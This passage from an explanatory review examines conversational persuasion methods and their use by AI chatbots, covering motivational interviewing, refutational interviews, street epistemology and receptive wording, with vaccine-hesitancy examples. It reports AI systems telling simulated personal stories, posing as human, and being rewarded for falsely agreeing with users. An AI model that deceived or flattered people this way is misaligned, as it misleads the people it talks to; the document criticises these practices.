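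The person in a chatbot's third-person story may not exist. Offer-Westort and colleagues wrote their chatbot's stories beforehand, which at least lets a human check each one before any participant reads it. That isn't possible when a language model composes its stories during the conversation. Unless someone supplies it with documented cases, the model builds a plausible immigrant from patterns in its training text.

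Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper, calling the personal stories in the instructions "simulated". In one of their sample chats, the AI mentions a mother who grew closer to her transgender son by supporting him. It doesn't name her, and a participant could not find out whether she was real. In another, the AI appeals to "those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", as though it were one of them. An earlier draft, *Can AI Reduce Prejudice at Scale?* (2024), describes a short typing delay that the researchers added to mimic human typing.

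An AI can tell a story honestly. Suppose the story is about Ana, who arrived in the United States at six and trained as a nurse but cannot legally work as one. If a real Ana gave this account in an interview, the AI can retell it and name the interview. If the details come from several people, it can say that the story is a composite. If the AI made her up, it can begin with "Imagine a woman who". Each time, the listener knows what kind of evidence the story is. "A nurse once told me" would always deceive the listener, because no nurse told the AI anything.

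An AI could also speak about people only in general terms, such as "many families find this hard at first". But *GroupEnvoy* (2026), about a chatbot that speaks for an outgroup in group discussions, starts from the argument that neutral, aggregated accounts fail to engage empathy and perspective-taking. General wording is the easiest to keep true, but if that argument is right, it is also the least likely to work. A labelled composite might be a reasonable compromise, because it still focuses on one person's situation.

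None of these experiments varied the label, so we don't know how much an honest one would weaken the effect. A simple test would give every participant the same story and randomly describe it as real, composite or imaginary, but it would be expensive to run. If a label halved an effect of 0.12, researchers would need about 4,400 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the loss, or about 1,100 if earlier attitudes explained three quarters of the variation in later ones.

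True stories can also mislead. Some immigrants have become nurses and some have committed murder, so an AI with access to enough interviews can find a true story to support whichever conclusion its operator prefers. A listener who hears only about Ana may feel differently about immigrants without knowing how common her situation is. The AI could add that figure to the story. The transcript analysis gives little reason to expect this to change the listener's attitude further, but the listener would be better informed.

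Campaigns could adopt some of this now. The founder of Convos.ai, which supplies campaigns with texting agents, told CBS News that its agent discusses only the material a campaign has loaded into it. That material could include true stories told with permission. But most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI, and a voter who thinks she is texting with a volunteer will naturally take a first-person story as the volunteer's own.

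## Motivational interviewing, from the clinic to the chatbot

Motivational interviewers contribute much less of their own material than deep canvassers, who bring a story to the conversation, because the reasons for change are supposed to come from the other person. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed the method. It began as a way of helping people with substance abuse problems, and health professionals now also use it for diet, weight and risky sexual behaviour (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025, *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*).

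People with such problems are often ambivalent about changing. A smoker may worry about his lungs and still look forward to every cigarette. If a counsellor tells him to quit, he will probably answer with his reasons for smoking, and hearing himself defend it could make him more attached to it, as happened to the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study. A motivational interviewer therefore doesn't argue when he resists. She listens for anything he says in favour of quitting and encourages him to say more.

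### Letting people make their own case

Suppose the smoker says, "I know I should stop, but a cigarette is the only break I get at work." The counsellor has four basic techniques. An open question invites more than a yes or no: "What would be different for you if you stopped?" An affirmation recognises an effort or a strength: "You went ten days without one last spring, which can't have been easy." A reflection restates what he has said so that he can hear and correct it: "You already think you should stop." A summary pulls several of his remarks together before the conversation moves on.

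The smoker in this example said two things, and the counsellor reflected back only the one that favours quitting. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing avoid arguing with clients, but they still steer them towards a particular choice.

Counsellors also give information, in a sequence called "elicit, provide, elicit". A nurse talking to the parent who fears that a measles vaccine would overload her daughter's immune system would first ask what the parent has heard about vaccines and immunity, and whether she would like to know what researchers have found. If the parent says yes, the nurse tells her a little, then asks what she thinks of it. If she says no, the nurse doesn't give the information. Fasce and colleagues describe a version for vaccination in which the last step is to confirm that the decision belongs to the patient.

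Correcting a false belief differs from resolving ambivalence because it can require information the person doesn't have. A smoker already knows that smoking is bad for him, so a good question can bring out a reason to quit that he has been avoiding. But a parent who has never heard how many antigens a vaccine contains has to be told.

Motivational interviewing could still change what she does. She may discover, as she talks, that she fears measles more than overload, and book the appointment without changing her mind about immunology. That would protect her daughter this time, but the same belief might lead her to put off the next vaccine. The information step could correct the belief, but only if she agrees to hear the information, and the method offers no particular guidance on refuting a misconception. *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* reports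 that health professionals have asked for specific training in dealing with vaccine misinformation, which motivational interviewing does not provide.

### New parents in Quebec and France

Some of the best-known work on vaccination took place in Quebec's maternity wards. In *A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques*, Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues (2018) found that babies whose mothers had an interview about vaccines shortly after giving birth were more likely to have had their vaccinations in the following months. The review *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes* reports that the mothers of 1,140 infants had an interview and the mothers of 1,343 did not.

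According to the review, the comparison group consisted of mothers whom the researchers had screened out or who had not consented. Mothers who decline a conversation about vaccines may already be less inclined to vaccinate, so part of the difference could have existed before the interviews. Gagneur, Battista and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards*, found that mothers were less hesitant and more willing to vaccinate after an interview than before it. But this comparison had no control group, so regression to the mean and politeness towards the interviewer could explain some of the change.

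A French trial avoided these problems by assigning mothers at random. *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* describes 733 mothers in two hospitals who either talked to a trained midwife or received a leaflet. Hesitancy fell by a third among mothers who had the interview. Relative to the change in the leaflet group, the interview reduced hesitancy by 5.8 points on a 0–100 scale and raised the intention to vaccinate by 0.6 points on a 1–10 scale. The effect was largest among the most hesitant mothers.

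These gains are modest but useful. However, they are changes in what mothers said, and stated intentions may reveal less in France than elsewhere because childhood vaccines are compulsory there. The trial also compared a whole conversation with a leaflet. A midwife can be warm, but she can also answer a mother's questions that a leaflet may not cover, so the trial doesn't show whether the warmth or the answers reduced hesitancy.

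### Adding a refutation

The empathetic refutational interview keeps the listening used in motivational interviewing and adds a correction. It comes from JITSUVAX, a European research project coordinated by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky. The project's name refers to jiu-jitsu, in which a fighter uses an opponent's force instead of resisting it.

Holford (2022), in *Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview*, explains that people's arguments against vaccines come from "attitude roots", such as distrust, fear or a dislike of being told what to do. A doctor can often agree with the root while rejecting the argument. For instance, she can grant that drug companies want to make a profit without granting that they have hidden the dangers of a vaccine.

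The interview has four steps, and an AI system could take the parent through them over several messages. The first step is to elicit her concern by asking, "What worries you most about her having this vaccine now?" Suppose she answers that her daughter is so small, and that there seems to be a jab for everything these days. This suggests she is worried about too much medicine. If she had said that the manufacturers were hiding something, the next two steps would have to be different.

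The system then affirms what is reasonable: "It makes sense to ask whether a child needs every medicine she is offered. Nobody wants to give her more than she needs." "Affirmation" here means acknowledgement, often with a concession, whereas in motivational interviewing it usually means recognising a strength.

The third step is the refutation, which should replace the mistaken explanation with a better one: "But a vaccine doesn't use up a healthy immune system. It trains it to recognise a virus." The antigen counts can follow as evidence. Finally, the system tells her about the danger of waiting, the chance of a fever after the vaccine, and the exception for children with weakened immune systems.

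For the experiments, Holford wrote a reply to the same overload argument, saying that without vaccines, our immune systems "risk being overloaded" by fighting infections they have not trained for. This is the jiu-jitsu part because it turns the parent's fear into a reason to vaccinate. The plain version opens with "That's not true" and gives most of the same explanation.

Holford recommends that doctors begin by treating vaccination as the default, with a line like "Let's administer your vaccinations today", because earlier research found that this works better than asking whether the patient would like to discuss it. The four steps of the interview are only for patients who then object.

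### What the affirmation added

In the JITSUVAX experiments, people read exchanges between a doctor and Tom, a man who opposed vaccination. In one experiment, with 1,100 British participants, people found the affirming refutation far more compelling than a one-line reply in which the doctor said only that she knew the vaccines were safe and effective (d = 0.92). That reply was a weak comparison because it gave no reasons. Even so, the two groups ended up equally sympathetic to Tom's argument.

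The last experiment was a much better test because it included a plain refutation. The participants were 700 Americans who did not have a positive view of the COVID-19 vaccines. The doctor in the story answered the two anti-vaccination arguments that each participant had rated most highly. The results below come from the published version, *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions*. Vaccine acceptance is an average of several answers on a seven-point scale.

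| Group | Doctor's reply | Page of vaccine facts | Support for the reply (1 to 7) | Change in vaccine acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | one line | no | 3.05 | +0.02 |
| Facts only | one line | yes | 3.05 | +0.15 |
| Plain refutation | reasons | yes | 3.19 | +0.09 |
| Full interview | affirmation and reasons | yes | 3.83 | +0.13 |

(The figure of 3.05 is the average for both groups that read the one-line reply.)

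Affirmation made people more supportive of what the doctor said. They also rated the affirming doctor as slightly more trustworthy and compelling, but neither difference was reliable after adjustment for their earlier attitudes.

On vaccine acceptance, however, the full interview beat the plain refutation by 0.04 points, with a margin of error of about 0.09 in either direction, so affirmation might have lowered acceptance slightly or raised it by as much as 0.13 points. Researchers would need about 1,600 people per group, instead of 165, to detect a real gain of 0.04, and a gain that small would hardly matter to a clinic. The group that read one line from the doctor and a page of facts did at least as well as the others.

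If affirmation helps people process a correction, as Lewandowsky argues, those who received it should have changed their minds more than those who read "That's not true", but they didn't. In a passage quoted in VaccineNation's *empathetic correction of misinformation for vaccine uptake*, the researchers acknowledge that affirming people "seems not to enhance belief revision", although it improves how people see the refutation.

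Even the improvement in support is hard to attribute to affirmation alone. The researchers removed the affirmation from the plain version but also deliberately made it colder and more impersonal, so some of the difference may be due to the coldness. Participants also only read about Tom's conversation, so the experiment tested the wording of a reply, which is most of what a chatbot can offer, but not the experience of having someone respond to your own worry.

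### Does explaining a belief weaken it?

Eliciting concerns was also supposed to reduce overconfidence. People often think they understand an issue until they try to explain it, so asking them to set out the causal steps behind their view might make them less sure of it.

The first JITSUVAX experiment provided some evidence for this. Researchers asked 226 unvaccinated Britons either to explain their position step by step or to list their reasons for it. Support for the anti-vaccination arguments fell by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, but only those who had explained their position became less confident that they could justify it. That difference did not reappear in the two later experiments that used the explanation task. Support for the arguments fell in those experiments too, including among people who had only written about music they disliked or read about dental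 hygiene.

Holford suggests that repeated questions may prompt people to reconsider. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, because the researchers had selected the arguments that each participant rated highest.

Holford is also reassured that asking people to explain their views didn't increase their support for the arguments. But in the American experiment, support fell less among people who explained their views than among those who read about dental hygiene. Explaining may therefore have protected the belief a little, which would be consistent with self-persuasion. The difference was small, and the previous experiment found none, so this is at most weak evidence of a risk.

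The task also had a higher dropout rate. In the American experiment, 47 people (roughly 12%) dropped out of the groups that had to write an explanation, compared with 6 (roughly 2%) from the groups that read about dental hygiene. Answering a friendly question is easier than writing out a causal account for a survey, but a chatbot that opens with demanding questions may still lose some users before it corrects anything.

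### The two interviews in Romanian surgeries

Fasce and colleagues compared the two kinds of interview in real consultations. They worked with thirty Romanian family doctors, training some in motivational interviewing and others in the refutational version, and leaving the rest untrained. The doctors then talked to 334 hesitant patients about vaccines against flu or HPV, a virus that can cause cancer.

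Patients' willingness to get vaccinated rose by 1.79 points after the refutational interview, 1.26 after motivational interviewing, and 0.43 with untrained doctors. But the refutational group started out much less willing than the untrained doctors' patients, which left more room to rise. After adjusting for this and for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found that only the refutational interview reliably affected willingness, and neither method reliably affected general attitudes to vaccines.

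The ranking was reversed for bookings. Fasce and colleagues found that patients whose doctors had learned motivational interviewing were more likely to report booking a vaccination, with an increase of 34%. The increase for the refutational interview was 28%, which was not statistically significant. These figures are close, and the study had too few doctors to tell them apart, so the results don't show that one method changes minds and the other changes behaviour.

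The trained doctors' patients were no more satisfied with their consultations than those of the untrained doctors. This seems surprising given the online experiment, in which affirmation improved ratings and little else. One reason may be that the study also led the untrained doctors to spend unusually long talking with patients, and these doctors said their patients were delighted. The trained doctors also had more to say, as well as a kinder way of saying it, especially if they had learned refutations.

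Interviews with the doctors also raise doubts about how faithfully they applied the methods. One doctor trained in the refutational interview admitted choosing which patients to talk to, preferring those who would have "something to discuss". Another, trained in motivational interviewing, had decided never to contradict patients: "I always say: 'Yes, it's true'." The doctor would then show them another side of the problem, but telling a patient that her mistaken claim is true goes beyond acknowledging it. An AI system told to be supportive could easily make the same mistake.

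### GPT-4 as interviewer

Training people in these methods takes time, whereas a language model needs only written instructions. Fasce and colleagues warn that without feedback and supervision, doctors are unlikely to keep using what they learn on a course. Quebec's health ministry chose to train dedicated vaccination advisers instead of doctors.

Argyle and colleagues wrote such instructions for GPT-4 in their two experiments on immigration and schooling. They randomly assigned Americans to one of four kinds of persuasion by the model or to a control, which was a message or conversation about board games. In each experiment, about 310 people received each kind of persuasion. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's view, or in a chosen direction if the participant was neutral.

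| | Knew the person's background | Offered arguments | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | no | yes | one message |
| Microtargeted message | yes | yes | one message |
| Debate | yes | yes | six turns |
| Motivational interview | yes | no | six turns |

The background included age, religion, income, job and political party, and the model had instructions to use these details without mentioning them. In the debate, GPT-4 made its case and answered participants' replies. In the interview, it asked questions and reflected the answers back, trying to help participants convince themselves.

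The generic message, the microtargeted message and the debate all had effects of similar size, while the interview was often the weakest. On immigration, the interview's effect on attitudes was too small to distinguish from zero. The same pattern appeared when participants said how likely they were to vote for a candidate who held the view GPT-4 had argued for. The researchers had predicted that persuasion would increase from the top of the table to the bottom. They expected people to respond better to a message written for them, better still to a conversation that made them think, and best to one in which they found the reasons themselves.

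Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could have reliably detected differences of about 1.5 percentage points between the methods. Few people dropped out, so dropout is less likely to explain the result than in Crabtree and colleagues' experiment. Interaction might still add a fraction of a point, but showing people one good message apparently shifts opinions on these subjects about as well.

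### Was it a fair test of the method?

Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments, so unlike a human counsellor, it couldn't carry out the "provide" step of "elicit, provide, elicit". Its side of the conversation looked much the same whether it was steering someone towards a liberal position or a conservative one. The experiment therefore tested motivational interviewing without the information, and this approach persuaded less consistently than information alone. The JITSUVAX result, in which a page of facts did as well as the full interview, is consistent with this.

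Yet the interview did change attitudes on schooling, where GPT-4 gave people no new reasons. Some participants must have thought of reasons of their own, or guessed which answer was expected and given it. A survey taken immediately afterwards can't distinguish between these explanations.

The participants may also have lacked the doubts that motivational interviewing tries to draw out. A smoker who goes to a counsellor has usually begun to doubt his habit, but someone who opposes immigration and is earning $3 for a survey may have no such doubts. The interview did no better than the other methods with neutral participants either, though they might seem closer to the smoker. But each condition had fewer than about a hundred of them, and people can be neutral because they don't care rather than because they feel torn.

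Vaccination and smoking would suit an AI interviewer better, since people often have mixed feelings about both. A trial would need to compare the full interview with a version that gives the same information without the listening. It would also need to record separately how people rated the conversation, whether their beliefs changed, and whether they booked a vaccination or tried to quit. If affirmation works as it did in the JITSUVAX experiment, ratings alone would make the warmer chatbot look successful even if it corrected no more beliefs than the blunt one.

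Besides persuasion, Argyle and colleagues tested whether the four methods increased tolerance of people on the other side of the issue. On immigration, none of them reliably did. On schooling, both conversations did, but neither of the single messages did.

This could mean that talking to the model made people more tolerant while reading its message didn't. Argyle and colleagues suggest instead that the subject may have produced the effect, because many of the conversations about schools were about tolerating different views. That explanation fits the debate well but the interview less well, since GPT-4 was not supposed to introduce arguments there, although participants could have brought up tolerance themselves. If the conversational format were enough by itself, it should also have made people more tolerant when the topic was immigration.

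## Street epistemology and correction by questions

Street epistemologists, like motivational interviewers, ask questions instead of arguing, but their questions are about how someone came to hold a belief, not about reasons to change. (Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.)

The philosopher Peter Boghossian introduced the method in his 2013 book *A Manual for Creating Atheists*. He described faith as "pretending to know things you don't know" and encouraged readers to see religious people as needing an intervention, although he wrote that the target was how people form beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. Street Epistemology International, the nonprofit that now promotes the method, concedes that the early version was more or less atheist evangelism. By its account, practitioners moved on to pseudoscience and the supernatural around 2015, still mostly trying to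 lower people's confidence, and began discussing subjects such as gun control and immigration in about 2017. The organisation now welcomes religious practitioners and says the goal is reflection, whether or not anyone changes their mind.

### The conversation, step by step

According to Perth Skeptics' *The Art of Asking Questions A Crash Course in Street Epistemology* (2019), the questioner first identifies a claim and asks permission to discuss it, then asks how confident the other person is that it is true, often as a percentage, and what their main reasons are. Ivan1248 (2023), on the forum LessWrong, suggests checking whether a reason matters by asking how the person's belief would change if that reason proved wrong. If it wouldn't change at all, there is little point in examining the reason.

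The questioner then asks whether the method behind the belief is reliable, for instance whether it could equally support something false. In *Street Epistemology*, Reagle uses a version of this test, asking whether we would accept a similar belief from a foreign ideology. The questioner finishes by asking for the confidence rating again.

Suppose the parent who is delaying her daughter's measles vaccine agrees to talk it over with an AI system. It begins by asking, "You think the vaccine would overload her immune system. Have I got that right?" She says yes. It asks how sure she is, from 0 to 100, and she says about 80. Her main reason is that her nephew had a cold for two weeks after getting three vaccines in one visit.

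"If his cold turned out to have nothing to do with the vaccines, would you still be at 80?" the system asks. Probably not, she says. "Small children catch a lot of colds. If he had picked one up at nursery that week, what would have looked different to his parents?" Nothing, she admits. "So could the same reasoning show that haircuts cause colds?" She supposes it could. When the system asks for her rating again, she says, "Maybe 60. But it still seems like a lot for such a small body."

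The questions settled the point about the nephew because the parent already knew that small children catch colds. Her remaining worry depends on how many antigens her daughter meets in a day, which she doesn't know. The system could ask her to guess, which might show her that she has no idea, but questions won't give her the figure.

### What evidence there is

Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of a full street epistemology conversation. Street Epistemology International says there is no scientific literature on the method specifically and its effectiveness is yet to be determined.

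The closest test is by Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. They surveyed 2,036 Americans and assigned most of them a conspiracy theory they leaned towards, ideally one they had rated about 8 out of 10. One group discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to act as a street epistemologist, asking first for their reasons and then for their doubts. A second group wrote their doubts in a text box, and a third wrote their reasons for believing. Belief fell in all three groups, with no statistically significant difference between them.

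So the chatbot had no clear advantage over an empty text box. It isn't certain that reflection lowered belief either, because the experiment had no group that rated the theory twice without reflecting. Regression to the mean could explain why belief fell even among people who had just listed reasons to believe the theory.

A fourth group wrote down doubts about ordinary statements on food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Their belief in these statements fell by about as much, and Meyer and colleagues warn that reflection could weaken true beliefs too. This is a problem for any method that only asks questions, because many true beliefs rest on trust. Another parent might believe vaccines are safe because her doctor told her so. If asked whether someone could trust a doctor and still be wrong, she would have to say yes, and she might lower her rating even though her belief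 is correct and her reason is good.

The participants most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, whom researchers most want to reach, showed no significant change in any group. Neither did those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. Meyer and colleagues suspect that people who gave this answer were really reporting how sure they already were.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

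Research on explanation makes street epistemology somewhat more plausible. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday objects and natural events, and become less confident once they try. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues extended the idea to politics. People who had to explain, step by step, how a policy would work realised that they understood it less well than they had thought, and then expressed more moderate views.

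The political result has not held up well. In three preregistered replications that Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported in 2021, participants again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions didn't become more moderate. In the JITSUVAX experiments on vaccination, even the loss of confidence appeared in only one of three attempts.

People can admit ignorance without changing their minds. A parent who realises she can't explain how the immune system works, for example, may see that as a good reason to delay vaccinating her child.

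Asking people to rate their confidence may itself change their answers. Double, Pinkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rating our certainty*, had 200 people say how much they liked a series of paintings. About half also rated their confidence after each answer, and they gave more extreme answers than the rest (d = 0.28). The same happened when people rated their agreement with general statements about the world. But when people estimated how old the paintings were, rating their confidence made their answers less extreme.

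Whether vaccines overload the immune system is a factual question, like the age of a painting, so asking the parent to rate her confidence might make her more cautious. If she hears the question as being about what kind of mother she is, the rating could make her less cautious. However, participants in these experiments didn't have to give reasons, whereas street epistemologists ask for the rating mainly to lead into a discussion of reasons.

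### Asking compared with telling

In an early experiment with AI, reported in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. An AI that was always right explained its assessment to one group and turned the explanation into a question for another, while a third group had no help. The people who were asked questions were best at spotting flawed statements.

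Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, got a very different result. They asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims as true or false, with optional hints in eight styles. Direct hints, which stated the key evidence, clearly improved accuracy. Socratic hints, which asked a question about what was missing, did not significantly improve it, although people spent 18.3 seconds longer on each claim than they did with direct hints. When people revised an answer after a Socratic hint, they moved towards the truth only slightly more often than away from it, but their confidence still rose.

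The experiment was exploratory. Each style was tested on a different set of five claims, some of which may have been harder than others, and participants couldn't reply to a hint as they could in a conversation. But one of Sabouri and colleagues' examples suggests why the questions failed. The claim is that Phil Knight created the company ASICS. The direct evidence is that he co-founded Nike, and the Socratic hint is "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" People can work out the answer from that question if they already know that Knight co-founded Nike and that the two companies are competitors, but otherwise they have to guess.

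In Danry and colleagues' task, the flaw was in the statement itself. An imagined example is "My neighbour fell ill after a vaccine, so vaccines make people ill." If an AI asks whether one person's illness is enough to show that, the reader can see that it isn't without further information.

The two results are therefore compatible. Questions can be enough when people already have what they need to see the mistake, as with a contradiction, a bad inference, or a standard of evidence that they apply to one claim and would reject for another. They are not enough when people are missing a fact. Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, which compared a standard AI with several altered versions of it, are consistent with this. The only altered version that did credibly worse was one that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument.

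Many real misconceptions involve both kinds of mistake, as the parent's does. Asking helps because her answer shows the system which kind it is dealing with. But a question about a missing fact can do harm if nobody supplies the answer. If the system asks how many antigens her daughter meets in a day, the parent might guess 20. If the conversation ends there and she later reads that the childhood schedule contains 165, she will be more worried than before.

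### Do questions teach people to reason?

Defenders of the method could reply that its questions are meant to teach people to check their own reasoning, rather than to correct one belief. If that works, people should later be better at judging claims that nobody has discussed with them.

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested this on about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The false claims paired real photographs with misleading captions. One group got links to sources, another got a written explanation, and a control group got no correction. The fourth group talked to a Socratic chatbot, which asked whether the caption fitted the image and the evidence, and where the claim came from, before giving its verdict. About a week later, many of the participants were tested again without help, partly on new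 claims.

| Correction | Accuracy straight afterwards (d) | Willingness to share false claims (d) | Change in accuracy over the week (points on a 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 0.02 | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| Written explanation | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Socratic chatbot | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.10 |

(All figures are relative to the control group.)

All three corrections made people less willing to share false claims, but only the chatbot improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and that gain was tiny. It doesn't show that asking people questions works better than telling them the answer, because the gap between the chatbot and the written explanation is about 0.05, with a margin of error of roughly 0.08, and the chatbot also told people the answer in the end.

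A week later the advantage was gone. In India, accuracy declined by about as much on claims the chatbot had never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot may have made people slightly worse at judging new claims. The evidence for harm is weak, since the overall decline was not statistically significant (p = .09) and one analysis of the American participants suggested the opposite. But there is no sign that people gained a lasting skill. One short conversation may be too little to teach it, and the researchers note that even an hour of in-person media-literacy training had no measurable effect in an earlier Indian study.

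Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) gave people more practice in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 participants judged real and AI-generated news items on their own, discussed the same items with GPT-4o, and then judged new ones on their own. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to persuade participants with evidence, so the study mainly tested whether telling people the answer teaches them anything.

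Discussing an item with GPT-4o raised accuracy on it by 21 percentage points. But on new items straight after the conversations, participants were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, didn't change significantly, though it should have risen if they were learning. It's unclear whether the AI caused the drop after the conversations, because nobody did the same three sessions without it. People may have become tired or bored. About a quarter of the participants still came to feel that the AI was teaching them to spot fakes, so users' own reports are a poor measure of whether they have learned something.

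Rani and colleagues also found that guiding questions were correlated with better judgment of fake items after the conversation (r = 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Questions about people's confidence, which street epistemology opens with, were correlated with worse judgment (r = −0.42). But the researchers checked up to 21 conversational habits, so a few would look important by chance. Guiding questions were also more strongly correlated with accuracy before the conversation (r = 0.46) than after it. Earlier sessions may have helped, as the researchers suggest, or GPT-4o may have asked more guiding questions about items that people were already judging well.

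### When questions feel evasive

Street Epistemology International accepts that the charge of avoiding facts is partly true, and that the conversations can seem unnatural. Practitioners held facts back partly because of the "backfire effect", the hypothesis that contradicting people entrenches their beliefs. The organisation acknowledges that more recent studies find this effect weaker than first thought, but it still worries that contradicting people damages rapport. Even so, it advises practitioners to answer clearly when asked for their view, and to avoid leading questions.

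The question about haircuts in the parent's conversation breaks that last rule. It has only one acceptable answer, and she can tell that the system already has it, so she may feel like a pupil being quizzed and doubt that the question is sincere. An AI system is especially likely to irritate people this way because they usually come to it for an answer.

Some of Sabouri and colleagues' participants complained about this. One wanted a hint with "no additional questions". Another, frustrated by a style that combined a fact with questions, stopped reading the questions and relied on the fact. But when participants ranked all eight styles, Socratic questions ranked about the same as direct hints, so the annoyance was far from universal.

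An AI system could avoid much of it by giving its view whenever the user asks. If the parent interrupts the questions about her nephew with "Just tell me, does it overload her or not?", the system should tell her that it doesn't overload a healthy immune system, and give her the antigen counts. It can still ask afterwards whether her daughter's immune system is weak, which it doesn't already know.

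## Receptive wording and concession

When the parent interrupts the questions and asks for a straight answer, the system still has to decide how to word it. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational receptiveness*, examined which words make someone who disagrees with you sound willing to engage with your view, a quality they call conversational receptiveness. It is easier to study than listening in general because a program can measure it from the text alone.

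### How the score works

The researchers asked people to reply in writing to someone who disagreed with them about confrontations between police officers and minority suspects or about how universities handle accusations of sexual assault. Other people who disagreed with the writer rated how receptive each reply seemed. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict those ratings from features of the wording, such as how often the writer used "I understand" or "not".

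They trained the first model on 543 replies. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues, in *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, later updated it with 2,860 replies, averaging about 70 words each, and 5,454 raters. A positive weight means that the feature went with a more receptive rating:

| Feature | Examples | Uses per 100 words | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
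| Acknowledgement and agreement | "I understand", "you are right" | 1.49 | about +0.26 |
| Hedges and subjective phrases | "sometimes", "I think" | 2.73 | about +0.04 |
| Positive emotion | "great", "not bad" | 3.23 | +0.029 |
| Reasoning | "because", "therefore" | 0.33 | −0.004 |
| Negative emotion | "terrible", "not good" | 4.45 | −0.006 |
| Explicit disagreement | "I don't agree" | 0.16 | −0.023 |
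| Limiters | "just", "only" | 0.39 | −0.053 |
| Negation | "did not", "never" | 1.80 | −0.071 |

(Each of the first two rows combines two features with similar weights.)

A phrase of acknowledgement or agreement raises the score about as much as six hedges. Negation lowers it most because it has the largest negative weight and is common.

Minson's team has also warned against explaining. Civic Science Fellows reports the team's finding that words like "because" and "therefore" can sound condescending to someone who is already defensive. In the updated model, though, these words barely lower the score, and it takes about eighteen of them to lower it as much as one "not". This helps anyone correcting a false belief, who can hardly avoid giving reasons.

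The score is a rough guide to how one reader will react. Given two replies to the same message, the model picked the one that a rater found more receptive 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Raters agreed with one another only 60.6% of the time, so the model matched a rater's choice about as often as another rater did. An older model of politeness picked the more receptive reply 54.8% of the time, which suggests that receptiveness involves more than politeness.

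A model trained on only one of the two topics worked almost as well on the other because it relies on style, not subject matter. For the same reason, it can't detect whether "you are right" is true. Training an AI system to maximise this score would therefore reward it for telling the parent that she is right about overload, whether or not she is.

### What happens to people who use it

*Why Won't You Listen to Me?!*, by Minson, describes a study in which 258 state and local government leaders chatted for 20 minutes with someone who disagreed with them. Yeomans and colleagues (2020) report that government executives rated as more receptive by their partners and by an algorithm also struck people as better teammates, advisers and representatives of their workplace. The executives' opinions of their own receptiveness did not predict these impressions.

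Wikipedia editors often argue about each other's changes. In the same research, editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from those who disagreed with them. The wording may be the reason, but editors who write this way may also be more careful in general, or avoid the ugliest disputes.

An experiment gives better evidence of cause. Writers who followed a short recipe based on the algorithm seemed more desirable as future partners, and readers found their messages more persuasive. Medical Xpress (2023) reports similar benefits from brief training before a discussion of the Black Lives Matter movement. But a message can win approval without changing anyone's mind, as in the JITSUVAX experiments.

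In a later paper, Yeomans and colleagues found that receptiveness encouraged receptiveness in return. They had tested whether it might instead backfire by making the speaker look unsure and encouraging an opponent to argue more dogmatically. In discussion forums for two online courses, more receptive posts drew slightly more receptive comments, and the pattern was about as strong between students far apart politically as between those close together. In randomised experiments, training one person in receptive wording made their political opponent more receptive too.

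Ethical Systems' *In confronting a polarized workforce persuasion is not the goal* notes that Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, has several publications retracted or under review. The note doesn't mention the work on receptiveness, but the retractions and reviews are a reason to value tests by other groups.

### A blunt reply, line by line

The recipe is called HEAR: hedge claims, emphasise agreement, acknowledge other perspectives, and reframe to the positive. Minson's sample phrases include "I think it's possible that", "I agree with some of what you are saying" and "I see your point". People need these phrases because, when researchers simply ask them to sound receptive, they tend to become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said. A language model told only to "be respectful" might make the same mistake.

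Suppose the parent has said that her daughter is very small and there seems to be a jab for everything these days. The blunt reply from the beginning of this example could change as follows:

| Blunt | Receptive |
|---|---|
| That is wrong. | You're worried that so many vaccines could be too much for such a small body. |
| Vaccines do not overload a healthy child's immune system. | *(unchanged)* |
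| The whole childhood schedule contains about 165 antigens, and your daughter meets 2,000 to 6,000 every day. | She already meets 2,000 to 6,000 antigens every day, and the whole childhood schedule contains about 165. |
| Children get more vaccines than they used to, but today's contain fewer antigens. | You're right that children get more vaccines than they used to. Today's contain fewer antigens. |
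| Measles itself weakens the immune system, and waiting leaves her exposed to it for longer. | Measles itself weakens the immune system, and having the vaccine now would protect her sooner. |
| A child whose immune system is already weak must avoid the measles vaccine. | *(unchanged)* |

The first line now restates the worry, which shows that the system has understood it. In an interview with DailyGood, Minson calls "I hear you, but here is where I'm coming from" a bad acknowledgement because the speaker claims to have heard without showing it.

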